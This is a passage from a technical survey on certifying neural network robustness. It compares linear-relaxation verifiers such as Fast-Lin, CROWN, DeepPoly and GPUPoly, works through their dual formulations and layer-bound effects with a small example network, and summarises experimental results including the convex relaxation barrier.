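The final margin adds little to this computation, because a classifier with ten classes needs only nine expressions at the last layer. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUS* when they compare back-substitution with backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients. Backpropagation usually starts only at the output, while back-substitution must start at every layer, including convolutional layers with orders of magnitude more neurons than the output.

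This still takes far less computation than calling a linear programming solver. On two MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues found that their method, Fast-Lin, certified ℓ∞ radii about 9% smaller than a solver-based method did. Fast-Lin took 0.16 and 1.1 seconds per image on one processor core, compared with 21 and 53 seconds for the solver-based method. They also tested an older shortcut, which multiplies the largest factors by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. Its certified radii were about 12 times smaller than Fast-Lin's on the first network and about 300 times smaller on the second, which had one more layer.

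### What each method chooses

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) groups the methods of Wong and Kolter, CROWN and DeepPoly into one family, linear relaxation based perturbation analysis (LiRPA). For ReLU networks, these methods share the upper line through (l, 0) and (u, u) and differ mainly in the slope of the lower line. The table adds DeepZ and plain intervals, and shows what each method gives for h3 in the small network.

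| Method | Lower slope for an unstable ReLU | Bounds on h3 | Bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | none, only 0 ≤ a ≤ u | [−2.5, 1.5] | −0.5 |
| Fast-Lin, Wong and Kolter | u/(u − l) | [−3.5, 0.5] | 0.5 |
| DeepZ | u/(u − l) | [−3.5, 0.5] | 0.5 |
| CROWN | 1 if u ≥ −l, otherwise 0 | [−4.5, 0.5] | 0.5 |
| DeepPoly | 1 if u > −l, otherwise 0 | [−2.5, 0.5] | 0.5 |

CROWN and DeepPoly follow the same rule except when u and −l are exactly equal, which almost never happens in a trained network but happens twice in the small one. Fast-Lin and DeepZ agree more generally, because both model an unstable neuron's output as u/(u − l) times its input plus an offset between 0 and −ul/(u − l), and the offsets of different neurons vary independently. Fast-Lin uses the sign of each offset's coefficient to pick the worse end of its range, and DeepZ does the same when it sets each noise term to −1 or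 1.

Using parallel lines takes less computation because the upper and lower bounds on a neuron then have the same coefficients and differ only in their constants, so one chain of matrix products gives both. CROWN needs a separate chain for each bound, which is probably the main reason it took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin in tests on a four-layer MNIST network and a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. Its certified radii were 19 to 26% larger. For the MNIST network under the ℓ∞ norm, the average radius rose from 0.0082 with Fast-Lin to 0.0100 with CROWN.

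The gain comes from neurons whose bounds extend further on one side of zero than the other. With bounds [−1, 3], CROWN uses the lower line a ≥ h, which is exact for every positive h, while Fast-Lin uses a ≥ 0.75h. With bounds [−3, 1], CROWN uses a ≥ 0, which is exact for every negative h. But CROWN chooses each neuron's slope without accounting for the later layers, so it can pick the worse slope, as it does in the table.

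For S-shaped functions, CROWN's lines are tighter than DeepPoly's. When the interval contains zero, CROWN's upper line starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to it on the positive side, at a point found by binary search. The lower line starts at the right end and is tangent to the curve on the negative side. For tanh on [−2, 2], both lines have a slope of about 0.58 and are 0.40 apart vertically, whereas DeepPoly's are 1.65 apart. CROWN took about 20% longer on networks with tanh, sigmoid or arctan than on ReLU networks of the same size.

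CROWN also allows quadratic bounds on each activation. These can follow the curve more closely, but the last step then becomes a quadratic optimisation problem, which is easy to solve only if the coefficients make it convex.

### The dual network

Wong and Kolter derived the same calculation from linear programming duality. Every linear program, including the one with triangles from the previous section, has a dual. This is a maximisation problem with one variable, called a multiplier, for each constraint of the original. Any admissible set of multipliers gives a lower bound on the original minimum, so a verifier that can construct one can prove a bound without solving the optimisation problem.

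For this linear program the multipliers follow the rules of a second network that runs backwards. Let c be the vector that picks out the margin from the last layer. The dual network starts with ν = −c and moves back through each weight matrix by ν̂ = Wᵀν. At a ReLU neuron it then sets

- ν = 0 if the neuron is always off, and ν = ν̂ if it is always on,
- ν = ν̂ · u/(u − l) if the neuron is unstable and ν̂ is positive,
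- ν = αν̂ if the neuron is unstable and ν̂ is negative, for any α in [0, 1].

The resulting lower bound on the margin is

J = −Σ νᵀb − x₀ᵀν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ l · max(ν, 0).

The first sum runs over all layers, ν̂₁ is the value that reaches the input, and the last sum runs over the unstable neurons.

Every part of this has a counterpart in back-substitution. The coefficients of the activations are −ν̂, and those of the pre-activations are −ν. A positive ν̂ means a negative coefficient, so a lower bound uses the upper line, whose slope is u/(u − l). The term l · ν is that line's constant multiplied by the coefficient. A negative ν̂ means a positive coefficient, so the bound uses the lower line αh, which has no constant. The term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ is ε times the dual norm of the input coefficients.

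In the small network, with h3 in [−2.5, 0.5], the dual network starts at ν = −1. Multiplying by the output weight, −1, gives ν̂ = 1, which the third neuron scales to ν = 1/6. Each of the first two neurons receives ν̂ = 1/6 and scales it to ν = 1/12. At the input, x1 receives 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 and x2 receives 1/12 − 1/12 = 0. The biases contribute 1 + 2.5/6 to J, the input contributes −1/6, the third neuron contributes −2.5/6, and the first two neurons contribute −1/6 each. This gives J = 0.5, as before.

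Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l) for every unstable neuron. The slope then no longer depends on the sign of ν̂, so the backward pass becomes a product of matrices. Starting this product from the identity matrix handles all neurons of a layer together. Their Algorithm 1 uses this to compute the layer bounds, beginning with the exact bounds for the first layer. For each further layer, it sorts the neurons into always on, always off and unstable, multiplies the stored matrices by the slopes and the next weight matrix, adds new terms for the unstable neurons, and computes the next bounds with the formula for J. Weng and colleagues noticed that Fast-Lin follows the same steps, although they had chosen parallel lines for speed, while Wong and Kolter justify the same slope by duality.

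Most of the computation in Algorithm 1 comes from sending vectors through the network, one for each input coordinate (784 for an MNIST image) and one for each unstable neuron, starting from that neuron's layer. Stable neurons need no such vector because their lines have no constant term. This greatly reduced the computation for Wong and Kolter's trained MNIST network, where only a few neurons were unstable and about 90% of third-layer neurons were always off. They still called the bound computation the part of their method that scales worst, and thought the method could not handle ImageNet's much larger images without further approximations.

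The dual can be formed in more than one way. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, attach multipliers to the equations z = Wa + b and a = σ(z), where σ is any activation function, and keep the layer bounds as separate limits on each variable. The problem then splits into one small optimisation per neuron, which has a closed form for the common activation functions. Any multipliers give a valid bound, so one can improve them by gradient-like steps and stop at any time. For ReLU networks, the best multipliers give the same value as the linear program with triangles. According to Gowal and colleagues, this method optimises the dual solution for fixed layer bounds, whereas Wong and Kolter fix the dual solution and concentrate on the layer bounds.

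### Taking the better of two bounds

Linear bounds can be looser than intervals. In the small network, CROWN bounds h3 by [−4.5, 0.5] and interval propagation bounds it by [−2.5, 1.5], so CROWN's upper bound is tighter but its lower bound is looser. The lower bound is looser because a lower line with positive slope allows negative activations, which interval propagation excludes.

Both intervals contain the true range, so their overlap, [−2.5, 0.5], does too. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, applies this at every layer, taking the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds before drawing the lines for the next layer. The interval pass takes so little computation that there is hardly any reason to omit it.

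Back-substitution also produces a candidate bound at each step. After each backward step, the verifier holds a linear expression in the neurons of some earlier layer, and inserting the bounds it already has for those neurons gives a valid bound without substituting further. According to Müller and colleagues, DeepPoly computes this candidate at each step and keeps the best. For the upper bound on h3, the candidates are 1.5 at the activations, 1.5 at the pre-activations h1 and h2, and 0.5 at the input. For the lower bound with slope 1, they are −2.5, −6.5 and −4.5, so the first candidate is the tightest and substituting further back doesn't improve it.

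### Running the calculation on GPUs

Back-substitution suits graphics processors (GPUs) because the expressions for the neurons of one layer do not depend on each other, so a verifier can stack them as the rows of a matrix and move them all back with a single matrix product. GPUPoly, a verifier by Müller and colleagues, does this for DeepPoly's relaxation and saves work in two ways.

First, GPUPoly skips neurons that turn out to be stable. A quick interval pass finds some of them before back-substitution begins. The candidate bounds reveal others during back-substitution, and GPUPoly then drops their rows from the matrix. Skipping stable neurons loses no precision because their relaxation is already exact, so tighter bounds on their inputs would not change any later line. In the small network with ε = 0.6, for example, intervals give h3 ≤ −0.1, so a3 = 0.

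The other saving comes from convolutional layers, where each neuron depends on only a small window of the previous layer. If a neuron's expression covers a window w neurons wide, then one layer further back it covers a window (w − 1)s + f neurons wide, where f is the filter width and s is the stride, the distance between neighbouring filter positions. For example, if the neuron's own layer has a 3 × 3 filter and the layer before it has a 2 × 2 filter with stride 1, the window is first 3 × 3 and then 4 × 4. All coefficients outside the window are zero, so GPUPoly stores only the window, as a small dense block, instead of a huge matrix of mostly zeros.

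The table compares median times per image with those of DeepPoly's parallel version on a 14-core processor. Both verifiers have the same precision. The last column shows how many of the correctly classified images among the first 500 the verifiers certified. DiffAI is a training method that makes networks easier to certify.

| Network | Training | Neurons | ε (ℓ∞) | DeepPoly | GPUPoly | Certified |
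|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | normal | 3,010 | 8/255 | 8.3 s | 9.1 ms | 334 of 493 |
| MNIST, convolutional | DiffAI | 48,000 | 0.3 | 12 s | 0.5 ms | 441 of 487 |
| MNIST, convolutional | normal | 88,000 | 8/255 | 271 s | 266 ms | 428 of 495 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | normal | 3,010 | 1/500 | 15 s | 8.0 ms | 219 of 282 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | DiffAI | 62,000 | 8/255 | 38 s | 0.7 ms | 127 of 226 |
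| CIFAR-10, convolutional | DiffAI | 230,000 | 8/255 | 309 s | 4.5 ms | 138 of 232 |

The speed-up ranges from about 900 to 68,000 times and is largest for the networks trained with DiffAI. The number of neurons is a poor guide to running time. The second network has 16 times as many neurons as the first, yet GPUPoly takes only a seventeenth of the time on it, probably because training for certification leaves few unstable neurons, so GPUPoly can drop most rows early. On a 34-layer residual network with almost a million neurons, also trained with DiffAI, it proved robustness in about 34.5 milliseconds. These times include protection against rounding errors, which more than doubles the arithmetic and is covered in a section below.

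The library auto_LiRPA, by Xu, Shi and colleagues, is instead designed for generality, since many modern networks are not simple chains of layers. In a residual network, the output of one layer also skips ahead and joins a later one. The library treats a network as a graph of elementary operations and passes coefficients backwards along its edges, much as deep learning software does with gradients. Where several paths meet on the way back, it adds their coefficients before continuing. The user supplies an ordinary PyTorch model and does not have to derive any bounds by hand. However, Müller and colleagues report that the library's full back-substitution did not fit into their GPU's 16 gigabytes of memory for most of the networks they tested.

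auto_LiRPA can avoid a separate backward pass for every hidden layer by computing the layer bounds with a faster method and using back-substitution only for the final output. The faster method may be interval propagation or forward mode. The computation for forward mode grows only linearly with depth, but it also grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Xu and colleagues tried several combinations on a Transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The model was trained in the ordinary way and classified 82% of the test sentences correctly. The perturbation replaced words with synonyms, so the last step uses dynamic programming instead of the dual norm. The algorithm goes through the sentence word by word and records the lowest value reachable with each number of replacements.

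| Words replaced, at most | Intervals | Forward mode | Forward mode, then one backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 60.6% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 40.5% | 44.5% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 35.0% | 38.7% |

The percentages are verified accuracies. Linear bounds raised the number of certificates from almost none to a useful level, and the single backward pass added about four percentage points. None of the three methods certified even 1% of the sentences on an LSTM, an older type of language network, with the same ordinary training.

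## How loose layer bounds weaken the final certificate

Layer bounds affect the final certificate through the lines that the verifier draws for each neuron. Suppose that a neuron's true range is [l, u], with l < 0 < u, but the verifier has only the upper bound u + δ. The upper line then ends at (u + δ, u + δ) instead of (u, u), and at h = u it lies above the ReLU by

|l|δ / (u + δ + |l|).

If the bounds are roughly symmetric about zero, this is a little less than half of δ. But a neuron in the next layer adds up many such errors. If it sums 100 of these outputs, each with weight 0.1, its upper bound can be too high by almost 5δ. Errors can therefore grow from layer to layer even though each ReLU shrinks them. Outputs with negative weights don't add to this error, because the verifier uses their lower lines, αh, which pass through the origin whatever u is. They add to the error in the next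 layer's lower bound instead.

Stable neurons add no such error, because their relaxation is exact, but loose bounds leave fewer neurons stable. When a neuron that is always off gets a positive upper bound, the verifier has to relax it and allow positive outputs that never occur. These outputs widen the next layer's bounds, which makes more neurons unstable. Wong and Kolter describe the outcome as too much "freedom" for the adversary, who can choose activations in later layers that no actual input produces.

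### The small network computed three ways

The small network from the first section has a true margin of 1 everywhere. The table shows what a verifier can prove about it with three combinations of methods. The last column gives the largest radius at which each combination certifies the network.

| Layer bounds | Final bound | Upper bound on h3 | Bound on a3 | Bound on f at ε = 1 | Largest certified ε |
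|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Intervals | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.875 |
| Intervals | Back-substitution | 1.5 | 0.375(h3 + 2.5) | −0.125 | 0.958 |
| Back-substitution | Back-substitution | 0.5 | (h3 + 2.5)/6 | 0.5 | 1.17 |

The middle row is the new one. With h3 in [−2.5, 1.5], the upper line for a3 has slope 1.5/4 = 0.375, so

f = 1 − a3 ≥ 1 − 0.375(h3 + 2.5) ≥ 1 − 0.375(x1 + 2) ≥ −0.125.

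The last two rows use the same inputs, the same lines for a1 and a2 and the same backward pass. Only the upper bound on h3 differs, yet only one row gives a certificate. Their results differ by 0.625, which matches the formula above for l = −2.5, u = 0.5 and δ = 1. Any upper bound on h3 below 1.25 would have given a certificate.

In the middle row, the verifier replaces h3 by x1 − 0.5, which never exceeds 0.5. This implies a layer bound of 0.5, but the verifier has already drawn its line using the looser bound of 1.5. The worst point of this relaxed problem has x1 = 1, a1 + a2 = 3 and a3 = 1.125. In the real network, every input with x1 = 1 gives a1 + a2 = 2 and a3 = 0.

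A loose upper bound also makes the lower bound matter. In the previous section, the lower bound on h3 did not affect the result because the worst case was at h3 = u, where the upper line meets the ReLU. With u = 1.5, the worst case is at h3 = 0.5, where the line lies above the ReLU. Replacing l = −2.5 with CROWN's −4.5 then lowers the bound on f from −0.125 to −0.25.

The radius at which h3 is treated as unstable also depends on the method. h3 can be positive only if ε exceeds 1.25, but back-substitution treats it as unstable from ε ≈ 0.83 and intervals from 0.625.

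Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through another network with two inputs and two hidden layers, whose exact output range is [−33, 18.89]. Interval arithmetic gives [−56, 32], and interval layer bounds with one backward pass give [−42, 24.3]. Most of the remaining error in the lower bound comes from the upper bound on one second-layer neuron, which computes 4a1 − 2a2. Interval arithmetic bounds this neuron by 28, which would require a1 = 7 and a2 = 0. But a1 reaches 7 only at an input where a2 = 6, and the neuron's true maximum is 22. Replacing 28 with 22 raises the lower bound on the output from −42 to −34.6.

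### Geometric and functional loss

At each layer, a verifier encloses the possible pre-activations in a simpler set, usually the box formed by the layer bounds. It then looks for a linear bound on the ReLU outputs that holds over this set. Chiu and colleagues distinguish the errors from these two steps. Geometric loss arises when the enclosing set is larger than the true set of pre-activations. Functional loss arises when the linear bound is looser than the ReLU outputs allow over the enclosing set.

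In the small network the pairs (h1, h2) fill a diamond, but the verifier works with the square around it. Over the square, the upper lines give

a1 + a2 ≤ 0.5h1 + 0.5h2 + 2 = x1 + 2.

Over the diamond a bound with the same slopes and a smaller constant holds:

a1 + a2 ≤ 0.5h1 + 0.5h2 + 1 = x1 + 1.

Since a1 + a2 is a convex function of h1 and h2, checking the diamond's four corners is enough, and the two sides are equal at all of them. The better bound gives h3 ≤ −0.5, so the last neuron is stable and the verifier obtains the true margin of 1. Back-substitution obtains only 0.5, and the difference is entirely due to geometric loss.

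CROWN's lower bound on h3 illustrates functional loss. The smallest value of a1 + a2 over the square is 0, but with lower slope 1 the verifier bounds the sum from below by h1 + h2, which can be as low as −4. Slope 0 removes this loss without changing the square. As described earlier, some choice of slopes always removes functional loss for a single layer and a box, so Chiu and colleagues attribute α-CROWN's looseness to geometric loss alone.

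Tighter layer bounds can remove only part of the geometric loss. The interval bound h3 ≤ 1.5 is too high, and a better calculation lowers it. The bounds on h1 and h2 are already exact, so the loss there comes from using a box at all. This loss can be large under the ℓ2 norm, because the corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Chiu and colleagues found that α-CROWN's margin bounds were close to those of tighter methods at small ℓ2 radii but fell much faster as the radius grew. Their remedy replaces the box with a better-fitting set, which a later section describes.

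### Why the smallest area can give a worse bound

The region with the smallest area does not always give the best certificate. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*. Their network has the same first layer as the small network, with h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2 both in [−2, 2], but uses sigmoids σ instead of ReLUs. The task is to prove that its output, 7σ(h2) − σ(h1), is positive.

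| Lines for the two sigmoids | Output range |
|---|---|
| Smallest area | [−0.079, 6.073] |
| Tangents at the two ends of the interval | [0.177, 5.817] |
| Best combination for this output | [0.307, 5.693] |
| True range | [0.334, 5.666] |

The property can be proved with the tangents but not with the smallest-area lines, even though the tangents enclose about six times as much area. The output is lowest at x1 = −1, x2 = 1, where h1 = 0 and h2 = −2. At h2 = −2, the lower tangent touches the sigmoid, while the smallest-area line is 0.055 below it, and the output weight multiplies this error by seven. At h1 = 0, the smallest-area line gives a tighter upper bound than the tangent (0.53 compared with 0.67), but this neuron has a weight of only −1. The best combination uses the smallest-area line for σ(h1) and the tangent for σ(h2).

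Zhang and colleagues distinguish neuron-wise tightness, which is assessed for each activation function's bounding lines separately, from network-wise tightness. Lines are network-wise tightest if no other choice gives a narrower output range. A gradient search can find them for a network with one hidden layer, but with more layers the problem becomes non-convex, because the lines in one layer determine the input intervals, and so the permissible lines, in the next.

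For deeper networks, they instead use a rule for single neurons. The upper line must meet the curve at the right end of the interval and the lower line must meet it at the left end, so the lines never widen the neuron's output range. They prove that this rule is network-wise tightest if all weights after the first layer are non-negative and each input's first-layer weights share one sign. All neurons then reach their highest values at the same input, so the combinations that a box wrongly allows in other networks don't loosen the bounds here.

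On 22 sigmoid networks with non-negative weights, the rule's average certified radii were 2 to 96% larger than those of three earlier verifiers. The 251% in the paper's abstract is the increase in the standard deviation of the radii across images, not in their average. Results were mixed on ordinary networks, which have weights of both signs. The rule's radii were 0.6 to 36% larger than those of the two strongest rivals, VeriNet and DeepCert, on all eleven convolutional networks tested, but 5 to 12% smaller on nine fully connected networks.

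VeriNet and DeepCert also draw their lines differently. VeriNet certified the larger average radius on 13 of 20 networks and DeepCert on the other seven, usually by only 1 or 2%. Zhang and colleagues then compared the two verifiers' layer bounds on two networks with five hidden layers, one where VeriNet certified the larger radius and one where DeepCert did. On each network, the verifier with the larger radius generally had the narrower layer bounds. This is only a correlation, because changing the lines alters both the layer bounds and the final backward pass.

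### Width and instability by radius and depth

If every neuron stayed stable, the width of the bounds would grow in proportion to the radius. Faster growth is a sign of relaxation error, unless the true output range also grows faster. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) reports that, in networks with eight layers, the width of the zonotope bounds divided by the radius rose by a factor of twelve as the radius increased a hundredfold. For a different enclosure, designed for this type of network, the ratio fell from 1.45 to 1.22. The true output set lies inside both enclosures, so its growth probably explains little of the increase in the zonotope ratio.

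Greater depth tends to weaken the certificate further, but not at a fixed rate. In the same experiments, the radius at which the special enclosure overtook zonotopes fell as the number of layers increased, but it did not fall measurably further between six and eight layers.

Later layers don't necessarily have more unstable neurons. Wong and Kolter's trained MNIST network, which had few unstable neurons overall, had the fewest in its third layer. More than half of the first layer's neurons were always off on average, and the second layer had more neurons that were always on than always off.

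### Experiments that change only the layer bounds

The cleanest way to test the effect of loose layer bounds is to vary only those bounds and keep the final bounding method fixed. The next section describes one such comparison, between the linear-programming verifiers LP-ALL and LP-LAST.

Marzari and colleagues replace the proved layer bounds with estimates. They run random inputs from the ball through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each pre-activation. For a single neuron, 4,603 samples are enough to be 99% confident that at most 0.1% of further random inputs will give a value outside the recorded range. They then used these ranges in an otherwise standard backward pass, which gave perturbation radii up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case verifiers could certify.

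That figure overstates what tighter proved bounds could achieve, because a sampled range always lies inside the true one and can be far too narrow in high dimensions. For example, a neuron that adds 784 inputs with weights of 1 has a true maximum 784ε above its central value, but several thousand random inputs would typically reach only about 60ε above it. Part of the gain therefore comes from ignoring the rare inputs that an attacker looks for, so the results are not certificates.

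De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, varied the proved layer bounds inside a complete verifier. The verifier uses branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into subproblems, for instance by fixing one ReLU as on or off, and bounds each separately. A split can tighten the bounds of all later layers, so the verifier's designer must choose whether to recompute them after every split.

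The experiments covered 100 properties on each of three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, which had 3,172 to 6,756 ReLUs. The radii came from a benchmark designed to exclude trivial and hopeless cases. The verifier used the same final bounding method and the same rule for choosing splits throughout. For the layer bounds, it took the tighter of Wong and Kolter's bounds and either interval or CROWN bounds.

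| Network | Layer bounds: Wong and Kolter with | Recomputed | Subproblems, average | Timeouts | Time, all properties | Time, solved properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Intervals | at every split | 94,959 | 11 | 527 s | 147 s |
| Base | CROWN | at every split | 56,824 | 7 | 385 s | 143 s |
| Base | CROWN | never | 97,219 | 7 | 329 s | 83 s |
| Wide | Intervals | at every split | 21,429 | 6 | 246 s | 32 s |
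| Wide | CROWN | at every split | 15,750 | 6 | 248 s | 34 s |
| Wide | CROWN | never | 43,953 | 6 | 230 s | 15 s |
| Deep | Intervals | at every split | 1,704 | 0 | 31 s | 31 s |
| Deep | CROWN | at every split | 490 | 0 | 18 s | 18 s |
| Deep | CROWN | never | 534 | 0 | 11 s | 11 s |

Replacing interval bounds with CROWN reduced the number of subproblems by 40% on Base, 26% on Wide and 71% on Deep. De Palma and colleagues write that it also saved time on all three networks, but their reported time on Wide rose from 246 to 248 seconds.

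Computing the layer bounds only once, before the first split, was the fastest choice on every network, although it led to more subproblems. The overall averages understate the saving because each timeout counts as a full hour. On Wide, the six timeouts account for 216 seconds of the 230-second average. Without them, computing the bounds only once cuts the average from 34 to 15 seconds.

Timeouts also distort the subproblem counts, because a faster verifier processes more subproblems within the hour. Deep gives the fairest comparison because it had no timeouts. On Deep, the older layer bounds needed only 9% more subproblems, and each subproblem took roughly 40% less time.

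Later verifiers have mostly kept to this choice, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) in *Clip-and-Verify*. They report that for a network with 6,244 hidden neurons, 800 to 1,600 of them unstable, fully recomputing the bounds takes about 10 seconds per subproblem. Their faster alternative takes 0.3 seconds. It keeps the stored linear bounds for every neuron and only minimises and maximises them again over a smaller set of inputs.

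The small network shows where the smaller set comes from. Suppose the verifier examines the case h3 ≥ 0. Since h3 ≤ x1 − 0.5, only inputs with x1 ≥ 0.5 can belong to this case, and the lower bounds on h1 and h2 rise from −2 to −0.5. A full recomputation would also change the upper lines to 0.8h + 0.4, giving h3 ≤ 1.6x1 − 1.7 ≤ −0.1, which proves that the case contains no inputs. The faster update keeps the stored bound h3 ≤ x1 − 0.5, so the verifier doesn't detect that the case is empty.

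Zhou and colleagues call this kind of update relaxed clipping because it encloses the remaining inputs in a new box. Their other version, complete clipping, takes more computation and keeps the linear constraints when it bounds each neuron. The table gives results on three benchmarks from a verification competition.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
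| lsnc | 142.3 million, 115 s | 92.4 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

The entries give the number of subproblems and the total time for the properties verified. Complete clipping always needed the fewest subproblems, 96% fewer on lsnc, but on nn4sys it took almost twice as long as no clipping. Some of the reduction comes from discarding inputs that the verifier has already proved safe, rather than from better layer bounds.

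Layer bounds may matter less in semidefinite relaxations, which constrain products of neuron values and can work without layer bounds. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) found that adding layer bounds did little to tighten such a relaxation and made it numerically less stable. However, Chiu and colleagues cite three earlier papers as evidence that tight layer bounds are critical for semidefinite relaxations of deep networks.

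## Solving the linear program exactly, and the limit it reaches

Back-substitution quickly gives a valid lower bound on the margin, but not always the best one the triangles allow. A linear programming solver can find that best bound. In 2019, Salman and colleagues ran one on a very large scale to measure how much certificates improve when the linear program is solved exactly. On most of their networks, the improvement was small compared with the gap that remained.

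### The linear program

For a network with m hidden layers and margin f = w·a⁽ᵐ⁾ + v, the program is to minimise w·a⁽ᵐ⁾ + v subject to

- x₀ − ε ≤ a⁽⁰⁾ ≤ x₀ + ε in every coordinate,
- h⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ for every hidden layer k,
- l ≤ h ≤ u for every hidden neuron,
- a = h if l ≥ 0, and a = 0 if u ≤ 0,
- a ≥ 0, a ≥ h and a ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l) if the neuron is unstable.

The variables are the inputs and the values h and a of every hidden neuron. The layer bounds l and u are constants, which the verifier must compute beforehand.

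Back-substitution chooses one lower line for each unstable neuron, while the linear program keeps both lower edges of the triangle. This makes no difference in the small network, because the bound on the margin depends only on the upper lines. With interval layer bounds, the worst point from the previous section (x1 = 1, a1 + a2 = 3 and a3 = 1.125) satisfies every constraint of the program, so the exact minimum is still f = −0.125. An exact solver cannot tighten the loose upper bound of 1.5 on h3, because that bound is a constant in the program.

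### LP-GREEDY, LP-LAST and LP-ALL

Salman and colleagues compare three methods that differ in where they use the solver.

- LP-GREEDY does not use it at all. It is Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1, which computes both the layer bounds and the margin by back-substitution with parallel lines.
- LP-LAST takes its layer bounds from the same algorithm and solves only the final program exactly, once for each rival class.
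- LP-ALL also uses the solver for the layer bounds. For each neuron it solves two programs, one that minimises h and one that maximises it, using only the layers before that neuron. The results fix the triangles for this layer, and the method moves on to the next.

In the small network, the bounds on h1 and h2 are already exact. LP-ALL solves two programs for h3, which give [−2.5, 0.5], and a third for the margin, which gives 0.5. LP-GREEDY and LP-LAST also give 0.5 for the margin, because Wong and Kolter's upper bound on h3 is the same as LP-ALL's.

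No method that relaxes each ReLU separately can give a better bound than LP-ALL. If one interval [l, u] lies inside another, its triangle lies inside the other's. Tighter layer bounds therefore shrink the set over which the program minimises, so the minimum cannot fall. LP-ALL starts from exact bounds in the first layer and then finds the best bounds the triangles allow, layer by layer. Intervals, DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly use the same triangles or larger regions, so their bounds are never tighter than LP-ALL's at any layer.

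This makes LP-ALL a good benchmark, but it is far too slow for routine use. A network with 10,000 neurons needs roughly 10,000 programs per image, even counting only one per neuron. At ten seconds per program, ten images would take more than 11 days on one processor. Salman and colleagues solved about 100 million programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 CPU-years, or roughly seven seconds per program. Programs for later layers took longer because they contain more variables.

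### Why dual methods have the same limit

Wong and Kolter form the dual of the relaxed program, while Dvijotham and colleagues form the dual of the original problem, which has exact ReLUs instead of triangle relaxations. Salman and colleagues proved that starting from the exact problem does not give better bounds.

Their first theorem says that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value (strong duality). For ReLU networks, this is the standard duality theorem for linear programs. The result is new for activations such as tanh, whose smallest convex region has curved edges. The usual condition for strong duality, Slater's condition, requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, which may not exist. For example, suppose a neuron's pre-activation is always −1 but the verifier only knows that it lies in [−1, 1]. The triangle has no height at h = −1, so the output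 can only be 0, and no point lies strictly between the edges. The theorem requires only that the functions bounding the activation have limited slope.

The second theorem concerns the dual of the original problem. For fixed multipliers μ and λ, this dual splits into separate pieces, and each neuron contributes the minimum of

μh − λa

over all points (h, a) on the graph of its activation function. This expression is linear, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull. Replacing the ReLU's graph by the triangle therefore changes nothing, whatever the multipliers are. For an unstable neuron the minimum is at one of the triangle's three corners, and all three lie on the graph. The best bound from this dual is thus exactly the optimum of the linear program with the same layer bounds.

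The theorem also covers sigmoid, tanh and max pooling, provided no pre-activation feeds two activation functions in the same layer. This condition excludes max pooling with overlapping windows. Salman and colleagues call the shared limit the convex relaxation barrier.

The small network reaches this limit if we change the margin to f = 0.4 − a3. The true minimum is 0.4, since a3 is always 0, but LP-ALL allows a3 = 0.5 and returns −0.1. It reaches this minimum at the input (1, 0), where h1 = h2 = 1. The triangles allow a1 = a2 = 1.5, which gives h3 = 0.5 and a3 = 0.5. The real neurons both output 1, which gives h3 = −0.5. Since the triangles are the smallest convex regions for single ReLUs, no choice of slopes or multipliers excludes this point.

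A verifier can beat a linear program that has fixed layer bounds by optimising those bounds together with the margin, as the next section explains. Passing the limit itself requires constraints that cover several neurons at once, which a later section describes. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) adds such constraints only for selected neurons, because computing them for all neurons takes much longer.

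### The 2019 experiments on robust error

Salman and colleagues tested whether the limit proved in theory matters in practice, starting with MNIST. They bounded the robust error, which is 100% minus the true robust accuracy. Successful attacks give a lower bound on this error, and certificates give an upper bound. The researchers also ran the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues, with a time limit of one hour.

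In the table, MLP-A has one hidden layer of 500 neurons and MLP-B has two of 100 each. The prefix NOR means ordinary training, ADV means training on adversarial examples found by PGD, and LPD means training with Wong and Kolter's certified bound. Where the mixed-integer column shows a range, the solver ran out of time on some images.

| Network | ε (ℓ∞) | LP-GREEDY, upper bound | LP-ALL, upper bound | Mixed-integer | PGD, lower bound |
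|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.02 | 35.11% | 26.41% | 10.16–13.48% | 10.06% |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.03 | 75.85% | 65.70% | 20.43–48.67% | 20.37% |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.03 | 13.40% | 10.04% | 4.18–5.78% | 4.17% |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.1 | 71.34% | 61.59% | 16.25–34.37% | 15.86% |
| ADV-MLP-A | 0.1 | 67.50% | 60.14% | 14.36–30.81% | 11.51% |
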